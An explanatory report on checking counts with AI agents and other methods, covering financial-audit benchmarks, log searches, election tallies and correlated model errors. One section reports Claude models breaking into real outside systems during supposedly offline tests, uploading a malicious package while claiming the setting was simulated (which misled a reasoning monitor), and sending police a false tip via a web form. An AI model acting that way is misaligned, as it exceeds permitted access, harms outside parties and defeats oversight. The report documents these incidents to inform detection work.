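Panda also wrote an ordinary program that tests 15 relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. Across all 1,985 cases, it flagged none of the sound accounts and found 53 percent of the errors. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 14 percent of those that involved the previous year's figures.

At the program's strictest setting, the size of an error made almost no difference to whether the program caught it. The program detects a deviation of half a percent as reliably as one of 20 percent if it checks the relationship, and misses both if it doesn't.

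Expanding the program to 30 rules let it find every error, but it also flagged every sound account, because the extra rules contained the same mistake that GPT-4.1 made. One rule was that spending on equipment equals all cash used for investing, which is false for any company that also bought another business. So a program should test only relationships that always hold. An agent is more useful for checking whether the remaining differences have an innocent explanation.

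*FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses errors that companies made in real filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard tag to each figure so that software can read it. The errors come from the messages of an automated checking system, so a program with fixed rules had already found all of them.

They gave 13 models excerpts of about 34,000 tokens and set three tasks:

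| Task | Cases | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the items with the wrong tag | 330 | DeepSeek-V3 | 12% |
| Name the type of error between two given items | 440 | GPT-4o | 92% |
| Find a reported figure and calculate what it should be | 332 | Fin-o1-14B | 14% |

The score for the first task is the share of cases in which the model named at least one of the wrong tags. The second task was much easier because the prompt identified the two items, included the fact that something was wrong between them and offered three possible answers, and auditors rarely get that much help.

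Current agents would probably do far better. The models tested are old, had no code tool and could write only 512 tokens, which left little room for working. Some lost most of their points on format alone. For example, about 71 percent of Fin-o1-14B's answers to the calculation task did not have the required structure. Most of the other models struggled in that task mainly with the calculation, which an agent can use code for. Wang and colleagues also included no filings without errors, so their results give no false-positive rate.

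### Breaches of accounting standards

Accounts can add up and still break an accounting standard, as they did when the software company recorded a year's subscription as revenue in January. To find that error, a checker has to read the contract and know when a company may record revenue.

*AuditBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of knowledge. It combined real financial tables with invented transactions and asked models to find the errors, explain them, cite the standard each one broke and correct the statements. The models could identify errors when they had the transactions for comparison, but were much weaker at explaining them and citing the right standard, and struggled to complete a whole audit. Similarly, the contradictions that models missed most often in FinBalance were those that depended on tax rules.

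A flag is of limited use to an auditor unless the agent gives a reason for it. If an agent reports only that revenue looks too high, the company doesn't know which entries to change, and it may have a good explanation for the figure. If the agent also cites the relevant accounting standard and contract, the auditor and the company can both check the claim.

Planning an audit also depends on rules. In *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), Helen Pierpoint of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) gave the same audit-planning task to Microsoft's Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3. The client was a fictional luxury retailer whose accounts contained warning signs, such as profit margins that rose while sales fell.

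International auditing standards require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue. Copilot did not list revenue as a risk. Claude listed it without explaining why it was significant, and Grok tied the risks it listed to the relevant standards. Claude also treated the company's long relationship with its auditor as a sign of low risk, and overlooked a new finance director and high turnover among the finance staff. All three rounded at least one percentage change incorrectly.

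A single trial with one invented company can't establish error rates, and newer models have replaced all three. But Copilot's omission is a useful warning, because Copilot produced its report in under 20 seconds and only a reader who knew the standard would have noticed what was missing.

### How large an error has to be

Auditors look only for material misstatements, so they set a materiality figure before they start testing, usually a percentage of a benchmark such as profit or revenue.

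The choice of benchmark can determine whether an error is material. In the ICAEW trial, Claude used 5 percent of profit before tax and Copilot used 0.75 percent of revenue. For a retailer with revenue of £200 million and a profit of £12 million, the first method gives a threshold of £600,000 and the second gives £1.5 million, so a £1 million error is material only under the first. Neither percentage is unusual, so someone has to decide which benchmark suits the company and record why.

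Auditors then work to a lower figure, called performance materiality, because small errors add up and some will escape detection. A 2017 review by the UK's audit regulator, cited by ICAEW, found that most firms set it between 50 percent of the full amount for risky clients and 75 percent for safe ones. If the full amount for this retailer is £600,000, the lower figure would be between £300,000 and £450,000.

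The percentages in Panda's test instead measure how far a figure is from its own correct value. A half-percent error in the retailer's revenue is £1 million, well above the £600,000 limit, while a 20 percent error in a £2 million interest bill is only £400,000. The smallest percentage errors in the test can therefore be the most serious in practice.

An agent should report every error it finds, with the amount and direction, and leave the materiality decision until the end. If the materiality threshold is £600,000 and the agent discards each error below it, it will discard ten £80,000 errors that together overstate profit by £800,000.

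### A hundred bad lines in ten million

Computers write a line to a log for each event, such as a login or a file download. After a break-in, analysts search these logs for the few lines that record what the attacker did. This resembles an audit, but there are far more records to search and a far smaller share of them are bad.

Consider a log of 10 million lines, of which 100 come from an attacker. An agent detects 99 percent of the malicious lines and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones:

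| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,099 | 9,989,901 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the agent's flags are genuine, and an analyst who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 337 hours to review them all. The agent is 99.9 percent accurate, but one that flagged nothing would be 99.999 percent accurate.

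Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common the malicious lines are to begin with. Let π be the true share of malicious lines, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, as in the correction for the retailer's complaints. The share of flags that are genuine, known as precision, is

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Here π is 0.00001, so dπ is about 0.00001 while f(1 − π) is about 0.001, a hundred times larger. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would add one genuine flag. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent.

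Small tests can't show that an agent is that good. If an agent raises no false alarms on n harmless lines, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false alarms is

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ 0.05

or 5 percent. To be 95 percent confident of a rate below 0.001 percent, a company would therefore need a clean run on about 300,000 harmless lines.

Grouping the flags makes them easier to review. A nightly backup program may cause thousands of identical false alarms, which an analyst can dismiss together. If most of the attacker's 99 lines come from one account, that account may stand out from the scattered false alarms. But grouping works less well against an attacker who uses many accounts or hides among the backup program's lines.

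### Following an attack through the logs

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can investigate an attack once they have a lead. The researchers, several of whom work for Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected its logs in 57 database tables. Each of the 589 test questions describes one security alert and asks for a fact connected to another alert, such as the identifier of an account involved in the attack.

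The agent has to write database queries, work out for itself what each table contains, and link one finding to the next. In the paper's example, an agent started from a user's login record, moved through two sets of email logs and reached the account identifier. Agents were allowed up to 25 steps in the main comparison.

A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn partial credit if it contains something the agent should have found along the way: 0.4 points for the last finding before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. These are some of the average scores:

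| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.582 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |

Claude Opus 4.5 answered at most 61 percent of the questions fully correctly, since partial credit can only raise the average. Its score ranged from 0.825 on an email fraud to 0.491 on a longer intrusion that began with a phishing link. Scores have risen quickly with each generation of models, and the test includes none newer than Claude Opus 4.5, so current agents probably do better.

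Agents relied heavily on alerts that other security software had raised. In a follow-up experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both the alerts and the raw logs, 0.459 with only the alerts, and 0.213 with only the raw logs. When the raw logs covered all 44 days instead of the period around one attack, its score fell to 0.184. Part of this pattern arises because Wu and colleagues built the questions from the alert tables. The pattern is still a reason for caution, since a new kind of attack may not trigger any alert.

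With up to three attempts per question, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.354 to 0.563 under one style of prompt. However, the harness used the answer key, which a real analyst wouldn't have, to decide when to try again and which attempt to keep.

Every question also assumes that an attack took place. Agents never have to examine logs from a week without an attack and decide whether anything happened, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. An agent could do well on it and still raise more false alarms than a security team could handle.

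### Finding some events is not counting them

An investigator who wants to know how an attacker got in can stop after finding one convincing trail. But to report how many customer accounts the attacker opened, they have to find all of them, and finding 40 only shows that there were at least 40.

The search tool may return only some of the matches. Wu and colleagues capped the number of rows a query could return so that long results would not fill the agent's context window, and many harnesses do the same. If 2,300 lines match and the tool returns the first 100, an agent that counts what it sees will report 100. It can avoid this by asking the database for the count instead of the rows.

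An exact count of matching lines may still differ from the number of events. One system may write "login failed" and another "authentication error", so a search for the first phrase misses the second. A search may also overcount, because a single login may produce a line on each of four servers.

The log can also be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the record of which requests the filters had flagged. A search of that record would have found nothing from those chats, however many dangerous requests they contained, so finding those requests required going back to the full transcripts.

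Checking a random sample of the unflagged lines is sensible, but it can't establish how many malicious lines were missed when such lines are rare. If an analyst reads 3,000 unflagged lines and finds nothing malicious, the true share could still be 0.1 percent by the 3/n rule, which would be 10,000 malicious lines in a log of 10 million.

### How Anthropic searched its own logs

Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. To find these few serious events, Anthropic had to search a very large set of transcripts in 2026, which recorded what each model wrote and did.

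According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30.

To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. A scan of the set revealed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

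This was an error in choosing which records to search, the same kind of mistake as opening only the first page of an export. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have found the fourth incident, because it was not in them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent.
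2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The four incidents involved seven test runs, so about one transcript in 69 million was a real case. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1 percent of the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage, people would have had to check 9,200 false alarms.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number to test it on. A search with only a 47 percent chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The result is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but it doesn't prove that there were exactly four.

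A model's account of its actions can also mislead whoever reviews the log. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Reviewers, human or AI, should therefore check what the agent did before reading its justification.

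Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published later, on October 9, describes four other, milder kinds of behavior, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in that case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the tip was discovered in Anthropic's test logs on September 28, more than ten weeks later.

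The tip was a few polite sentences typed into an ordinary web form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms. A search for hacking would probably miss such a transcript, and a search for broken instructions might too. People can search for a type of misbehavior only after they think of it or notice an example by chance. Anthropic's October report therefore refers to the cases "identified to date", so its list is a minimum.

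## Counting votes

Election officials have to settle the count from the paper alone. Because the vote is secret, they can't trace a ballot back to the voter to check it, whereas a bookkeeper can call the supplier named on an invoice.

### Scanners, hand counts and tally sheets

No election authority appears to use a language model or an AI agent in an official count, and there is no well-documented case from a union or company ballot either.

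Most US jurisdictions count paper ballots with optical scanners. Verified Voting (2023), a nonpartisan group that works on election technology, considers this the best method for election night because the machines count large numbers of ballots quickly. Georgia's voters choose on a touchscreen that prints a paper ballot, then put the ballot into a scanner (Brumback, *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, 2026). Britain, France and Germany count by hand. India uses electronic voting machines, and officials at each counting table enter the machines' totals into software described in the Election Commission of India's *Technology in Counting and Decleration* (2024).

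In Indonesia and Peru, staff at each polling station count the ballots and write the totals on a tally sheet. Other officials then add up the totals from all the sheets. After Peru's presidential runoff in June 2026, 126 computing centers processed 92,766 tally sheets, according to Andina's *Peru 2026 Elections* (2026).

A ballot scanner's software looks for marks in set places on the paper and adds them up by fixed rules. The scanner is not an AI agent, because it does not interpret requests or decide what to do next, but it can still miscount. Verified Voting describes a 2006 primary in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, in which misprogrammed scanners produced the wrong winner until officials counted by hand. In Napa County, California, in 2004, scanners failed to detect the ink in many gel pens, and a recount recovered almost 6,700 votes.

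The Indian state of Bihar has come closer to using AI in an official count. In 2021, the company Staqu announced that its video software would count votes in local elections by reading voting machine screens through a camera (Rediff, 2021). The state's election commission still listed "OCR based Counting" in its 2024 presentation *Fortifying Electoral Integrity*. OCR (optical character recognition) turns images of text into characters. According to Patna Press, the system keeps video and time-stamped logs that let officials check its readings.

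### Handwritten tally sheets in Indonesia

Indonesia tried OCR on a much larger scale in its February 2024 general election. Polling staff photographed their handwritten tally sheets with an app called Sirekap, which converted the figures and sent them to a public website. The legally valid result came from a separate count, in which officials added up the sheets in stages from district to national level.

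The website soon showed impossible numbers. At one polling station, it gave Prabowo Subianto 884 votes instead of 84 and Ganjar Pranowo 817 instead of 17, according to a Tempo article reposted by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2024). It also showed more votes than registered voters at some stations, according to The Jakarta Post's *New vote counting platform criticized over data errors* (2024). A program could have caught those cases before the website published them.

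An expert witness for Indonesia's election commission said that the Sirekap software was rated 99 percent accurate but reached at most 93 percent in practice, according to the Constitutional Court's *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (2024). He blamed varied handwriting, poor phone cameras and folded paper.

Each presidential tally sheet had figures for three candidates. If the app read each figure correctly 93 percent of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all three right at

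0.93^3 ≈ 0.80

or 80 percent of stations, and make at least one mistake at the other 20 percent. The election commission first reported errors at 2,325 of the 823,236 stations, according to VOI's *KPU Chairman Concerning Misinput In Sirekap*. By February 27 it had corrected the presidential figures for 154,541 stations, or 19 percent, as VOI's *KPU Has Corrected The Anomaly Data For The 2024 Presidential Election* (2024) reported. The close match may be partly luck, because the expert gave 93 percent as the best accuracy, not the average.

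#### Which candidate gained

JagaSuara, a citizens' monitoring project, compared the app's figures with the tally sheets and found errors at about 19,000 stations, most of them still uncorrected. Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS* (2024) gives the effect on each candidate:

| Candidate | Votes wrongly added | Votes wrongly left out | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|
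| Prabowo Subianto (winner) | 472,155 | 329,680 | +142,475 |
| Anies Baswedan | 403,276 | 78,740 | +324,536 |
| Ganjar Pranowo | 394,990 | 32,757 | +362,233 |

The article prints 493,276 for the votes added to Anies, but only 403,276 fits its net figure.

The errors gave every candidate extra votes, and JagaSuara described them as random for that reason. But the two losers gained more than Prabowo, which cut his lead over Anies by about 182,000 votes and over Ganjar by about 220,000.

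This is probably because a misreading can add hundreds of votes to any candidate but can't remove more votes than the candidate has. Figures that were too high were off by an average of 111 to 120 votes for all three candidates. Figures that were too low were off by an average of 48 votes for Prabowo, 18 for Anies and 12 for Ganjar. Prabowo's figures were also too low more often, in 6,806 cases compared with 4,272 for Anies and 2,723 for Ganjar.

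### Language models on tally sheets and forms

Sirekap's OCR is older technology, and current language models that accept images may read handwriting better. No one seems to have published an error rate for such a model on a large set of real ballots, so the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of documents.

In *TableVision*, Zhou and Snyder (2026) used Claude models to digitize printed US election returns. On three poorly scanned pages from 1888, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put 99.2 percent of 1,494 figures in the right row and column, which leaves about 12 errors. Each column held one candidate's votes in one county, and the errors affected 10 of the 77 columns.

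Some errors in such tables leave every digit correct. In one volume, a thick printed line shifted the software's column boundaries, and the software assigned one candidate's votes to another. The votes still added up to the printed total because the total had shifted to the wrong candidate too.

Zhou and Snyder accepted a column only if its figures added up exactly to the printed total. On the 1888 pages, 51 columns passed, and all were correct. In a larger set from Wisconsin, they could compare 934 accepted columns with official county figures, and 933 matched. They also did not use the total to work out an illegible figure. In Polk County, Iowa, the other figures in a column added up to 12,354 and the printed total was 12,621, but they left the cell blank instead of entering 267. Such a plug, a number entered to make the column add up, would have hidden any misreading elsewhere in the column.

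Reading a ballot involves interpreting marks as well as text. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on scanned medical questionnaires and reports more than 90 percent accuracy for most types of form. Human review raised this to over 97.5 percent while still saving two-thirds of the manual work. On 100,000 ballots, 97.5 percent accuracy would mean 2,500 misread votes. A vote moved from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two, so in the worst case the lead would be wrong by 5,000. Ballots may be easier to read than these questionnaires, but this would need to be tested.

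#### A private count in Peru

Before Peru's 2026 runoff, an association called Unión Naval asked party observers and polling staff for photographs of tally sheets to run a parallel count, according to Panamericana Televisión's *Segunda Vuelta Electoral* (2026). By the morning after the vote, the group had tallied 90,032 sheets with the help of AI and had Keiko Fujimori ahead of Roberto Sánchez by 50.17 to 49.83 percent, its representative said in Panamericana Noticias' *Elecciones 2026* (2026). More than three weeks after the vote, the same program reported that the official count had ended with Fujimori ahead by just over 49,000 votes.

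The group had the right winner, but this is weak evidence that it read the sheets accurately. A lead of 49,000 votes is about half a vote per tally sheet, so a very small average bias toward Sánchez could have reversed the result. The group's count put the lead at 0.34 percentage points, compared with about 0.27 in the official count. Without error rates for individual sheets, nobody can tell how much of this difference came from misreadings and how much from missing sheets.

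Stanford FSI reports that researchers also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on official scans of more than 87,000 sheets from Peru. They used it to find out when polling stations opened, not to count votes, and people then checked the times by hand.

Peru's election office, ONPE, has also tried to reduce problems with tally sheets by giving polling stations software that supports the count. According to ONPE, officials held back 17.84 percent of tally sheets in Lima and Callao in 2021 because of problems, compared with 4.00 percent of those produced with the software in 2026. The two elections differed in other ways, so the software may not explain the whole improvement.

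### Misreadings that changed a simulated winner

Indonesia's errors did not change who won, but random misreadings can change the result of a very close race. Australian voters elect senators by ranking either parties or individual candidates with handwritten numbers. Software and a person each read most ballots, and a computer compares the two readings.

*Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) estimates how often a digit was still wrong afterward. Officials had found four errors in a check of 1,510 ballots, which suggests an error rate of about 0.04 percent per digit. The researchers also had 15 colleagues look up their own ballots in the published data. Three each found one number that differed from their notes, which suggests a rate of at most about 0.13 percent. Because both samples are small, the estimated range is 0.01 to 0.38 percent.

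They then added random misreadings to the published votes from all 16 state and territory Senate elections in 2016 and 2019, and repeated each count 1,000 times. At error rates up to 1 percent per digit, the only result that ever changed was Tasmania's in 2016, where Nick McKim had won the last seat by 141 votes. As the error rate rose, Kate McCulloch won more of the simulated counts, and at 1 percent she won consistently. The turning point was about 0.5 percent, somewhat above the estimated real rates.

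The errors hurt McKim more because of the rules for valid ballots. A ballot that ranks individual candidates must have each number from 1 to 6 exactly once, while one that ranks parties needs only a single 1. If software misreads 0.5 percent of digits, about 3 percent of candidate ballots become invalid, but only about 0.5 percent of party ballots. About 30 percent of the ballots that favored McKim over McCulloch ranked candidates, compared with 19 percent of those that favored McCulloch.

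### How accurately people count

People make mistakes too, even with small piles of ballots. In *Post-Election Auditing Effects of Procedure and Ballot Type on Manual Counting Accuracy* (Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert, 2012), groups of participants counted two contests on 120 ballots. Forty percent of groups reported the wrong number of valid ballots, and 46.7 percent gave a wrong count for at least one of four candidates. The average error in a candidate's count was 1.4 percent.

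The groups used one of two common procedures, which Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012) describes:

- In "read and mark", one person reads each vote aloud, a second checks that it matches the ballot, and two others record it. The error rate was 0.5 to 1 percent.
- In "sort and stack", three people sort the ballots into a pile for each choice and count the piles. The error rate was up to 2 percent.

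The second contest took about 14 minutes, or seven seconds a ballot. At that speed, one team would need about 194 hours to count a single contest on 100,000 ballots.

*Using Recounts to Measure the Accuracy of Vote Tabulations* (Ansolabehere and Reeves, 2012) compared original counts with recounts in New Hampshire elections from 1946 to 2002 and found that scanners counted votes more accurately than people did.

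People also make mistakes when copying figures. Zhou and Snyder had two students type 1,356 figures from clearly legible pages. One student misread two figures, and the other put 72 figures in the wrong place, usually one row too high or too low. No study has given people and a current language model the same ballots, so it is unclear which would make fewer mistakes.

### Checking the winner with a random sample

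Scanners, people and AI models can all miscount, so officials need a check that does not depend on trusting any of them. All but five US states require some kind of audit after an election, according to MIT Election Lab's *Election Audits* (2023). The strongest kind is a risk-limiting audit, in which people examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the highest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. The statistician Philip Stark first described the method in 2008 and developed it with Mark Lindeman, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026).

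Suppose there are two candidates, and the reported winner has a share s of the votes. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the score by 2s for each vote for the reported winner and by 2(1 − s) for each vote for the other candidate. With a risk limit of 5 percent, they confirm the result once the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

If the election was really a tie, each draw multiplies the score by an average of

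½ × 2s + ½ × 2(1 − s) = 1

so the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the average multiplier is below 1. If the reported result is correct, the score tends to grow, and the auditors typically need about

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m²

ballots, where α is the risk limit and m is the margin as a share of the votes. For a 5 percent limit, this is about 6/m².

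The auditors need far fewer ballots if the counting system saved a record of how it read each one, because they can then compare each paper ballot with its own record. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so if the reported winner is wrong, at least a share m/2 of the records must be wrong. The chance that n randomly drawn ballots all match their records is then at most

(1 − m/2)^n

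To keep the chance of missing a wrong outcome to at most α, auditors have to compare about n = 2 ln(1/α)/m randomly drawn paper ballots with their machine records, where m is the winner's margin as a share of all ballots cast. For a 5 percent limit, n is about 6/m. If the auditors find a mismatch in the winner's favor, they have to draw more ballots.

| Margin | Ballots needed, paper only | Ballots needed, paper compared with records |
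|---|---|---|
| 20 points (60 to 40 percent) | about 150 | about 30 |
| 2 points (51 to 49 percent) | about 15,000 | about 300 |
| 0.27 points, as in Peru | more than 800,000 | about 2,200 |

For large elections, the number of ballots an audit must check hardly depends on how many people voted. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) calculated that, with a 5 percent risk limit, a paper-only audit of 1 percent of ballots would have had at least a 99 percent chance of confirming the 2016 US presidential result in 42 states, if the reported margins were correct.

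Neither formula includes the accuracy of whatever counted the votes. The auditors use only the reported result, the paper ballots and any saved records, so the same audit would work for a scanner, a hand count or an AI agent. An agent that read one ballot image at a time and saved each answer with an image number would produce the records needed for the smaller sample, as long as auditors could match each number to its paper ballot.

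The method depends on the paper trail. Appel and Stark (2020) argue that a computer count can be trustworthy if the paper trail is trustworthy. If someone has replaced ballots, or if voters did not notice that a touchscreen printed the wrong name, the audit will confirm whatever the paper shows. Auditors also have to draw from the ballots themselves, not from scanned images, which can be missing or altered. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) proposes that when auditors can't find a ballot they have drawn, they treat it as the worst possible case for the reported winner.

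The draw also has to be unpredictable. Anyone who knew in advance which 300 ballots the auditors would check could leave those alone and change the count of the others. Officials should therefore lock the reported result and the saved records before they make the draw, for example by rolling dice in public.

A successful audit confirms the winner but not the exact totals. If the winner leads by 20 points among 100,000 voters, the count could be wrong by several thousand votes and still pass.

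## Automatic checks and second counts

Election auditors check a count against paper ballots, which the counting system can't change. A company can similarly check its ledger against invoices and bank statements, and a program can do most of the comparing. The company can also have the agent, or a different model, redo the work. A second count is easy to arrange but helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

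### Control totals

Suppose an agent has to post 250 supplier invoices that total $184,300. Someone records both figures before the agent starts, and a program later compares them with the ledger. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General describes the paper version of this control, in which each batch of documents gets a control sheet with the number of documents, the total of one key field and the name of whoever submitted the batch.

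A third figure, called a hash total, is the sum of the invoice numbers. It has no meaning of its own, but it changes if the agent swaps one document for another. Suppose the agent leaves out invoice 7731, for $420, and posts invoice 7702, also for $420, twice. The ledger still has 250 entries worth $184,300, but the sum of the invoice numbers is 29 too low.

Checking each account separately can catch errors that a grand total misses, such as two opposite errors in different accounts that cancel out. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), a simulation of a town, a second program recomputed every main result from the raw data. For each resident, the change in money held had to equal the sum of that resident's transactions. A comparison of the detailed record of model calls with the overall token count failed in 18 of 91 runs because the record left out some malformed replies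 that the count included.

### Which check catches which error

In this table, the outside record is a bank or supplier statement. The rerun and the second model each start from scratch, and software compares their entries with the originals one by one.

| Error | Debits equal credits | Control total from the source | Match to an outside record | Rerun of the same agent | Count by a different model |
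|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted record | No: both sides are missing | Yes: the count and amount are too low | Yes, if the other party recorded it | Sometimes: finds a random skip, but not a file the agent never opens | Sometimes: not if both models get the same incomplete file |
| Duplicate | No: each copy balances | Yes, unless the source also holds two copies | Yes: one copy has no partner | Sometimes: not if the agent always takes the copy for a new invoice | Sometimes: the other model may recognize the copy |
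| Wrong amount | Only if the two sides differ | Yes: the amount is off, though the count is right | Yes: the amounts differ | Sometimes: finds a slip, but not a digit the agent always misreads | Often, but both may misread a faint digit |
| Wrong account | No: the entry still balances | No: the total is unchanged | Rarely: a bank statement doesn't show the account | Sometimes: only if the agent's choice varies | Sometimes: only if the other model knows the rule |
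| Invented record | No: an invented entry can balance | Yes: the count and amount are too high | Yes: it has no partner | Usually: a new run is unlikely to invent the same entry | Usually: another model is unlikely to invent it too |
| Two errors that cancel | No: the columns still agree | Not in the amount, though the count or hash total may differ | Yes, if software matches each line and not just the balance | Sometimes: if at least one error is random | Sometimes: if the models don't share both errors |

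The weakest row is the one for the wrong account, which is a common kind of error. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) had three agents answer 540 questions about company filings and checked every number in the answers. In between 67.5 and 81.8 percent of the faulty claims, the number matched its source or followed from correct arithmetic but referred to the wrong thing. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that an investment group held 256 shares of a company. The filing gave that figure for one firm in the group, while the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. The agents' limited search tool caused some of these errors, but a program that only looked for each number in the source would still have accepted them.

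Recalculating finance agents' answers finds few of their errors. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 190 wrong answers by finance agents. In 76 percent, the evidence was missing, wrong or unsupported, and in 17 percent the agent had used the wrong definition or method. Only two answers were wrong because of an error in arithmetic, a sign or an accounting identity. No person checked the classification, so the shares are approximate.

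Guan and colleagues' own checker uses a model to identify the figures behind an answer, then applies fixed rules to their source, period, unit and formula. It can accept an answer, reject it, or abstain when evidence is missing. On questions about figures that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 97.0 percent of its decisions were correct, compared with 58.0 percent for an AI judge. It did worse on the finance agents' longer answers, and 23 percent of the ones it accepted were wrong.

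### How shared errors hide

Suppose two models each sort 10,000 expenses into business and private, and each is wrong on 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the records. If half of each model's errors fall on the same records, both are wrong on about 2.5 percent:

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 9,025 | 9,250 |
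| One wrong, so they disagree | 950 | 500 |
| Both wrong, so they agree | 25 | 250 |

When the models share errors, they disagree on only about half as many records, which makes the comparison look more reassuring even though ten times as many mistakes go undetected.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share of records on which both are wrong is

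p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. In the example, sharing half the errors corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

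Later studies found the same pattern. On questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

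k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives about 2.2 for the nine judges. With more judges of the same kind, it could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so the correlation may be lower for clear invoices. If it were the same, two models that each erred on 5 percent of records would both be wrong on 2.1 percent.

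The evidence closest to clerical work comes from medical research. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on copying 384 items of data from eight published studies. Both were wrong on 15 items, only GPT-5.2 on nine and only Gemini on five. At these error rates of 5 to 6 percent, both would be wrong on about one item if their errors were independent. Comparing their answers would have revealed any of the 15 on which they gave different wrong answers.

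Choosing a second model from a different family is sensible but may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes that read each model's judgement from its internal states. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The second model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

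Shared errors can also come from the instructions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Later researchers pointed to ambiguous and incomplete specifications as one important cause. If the wholesaler from earlier doesn't tell its agents how to treat part-paid invoices, two unrelated models may both leave them out.

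### Reruns and majority votes

A rerun has even more in common with the first attempt, because it uses the same model. In the test by Ait Hou and colleagues, a Qwen model turned odd counts into even ones, and it would probably give the same wrong number if run again.

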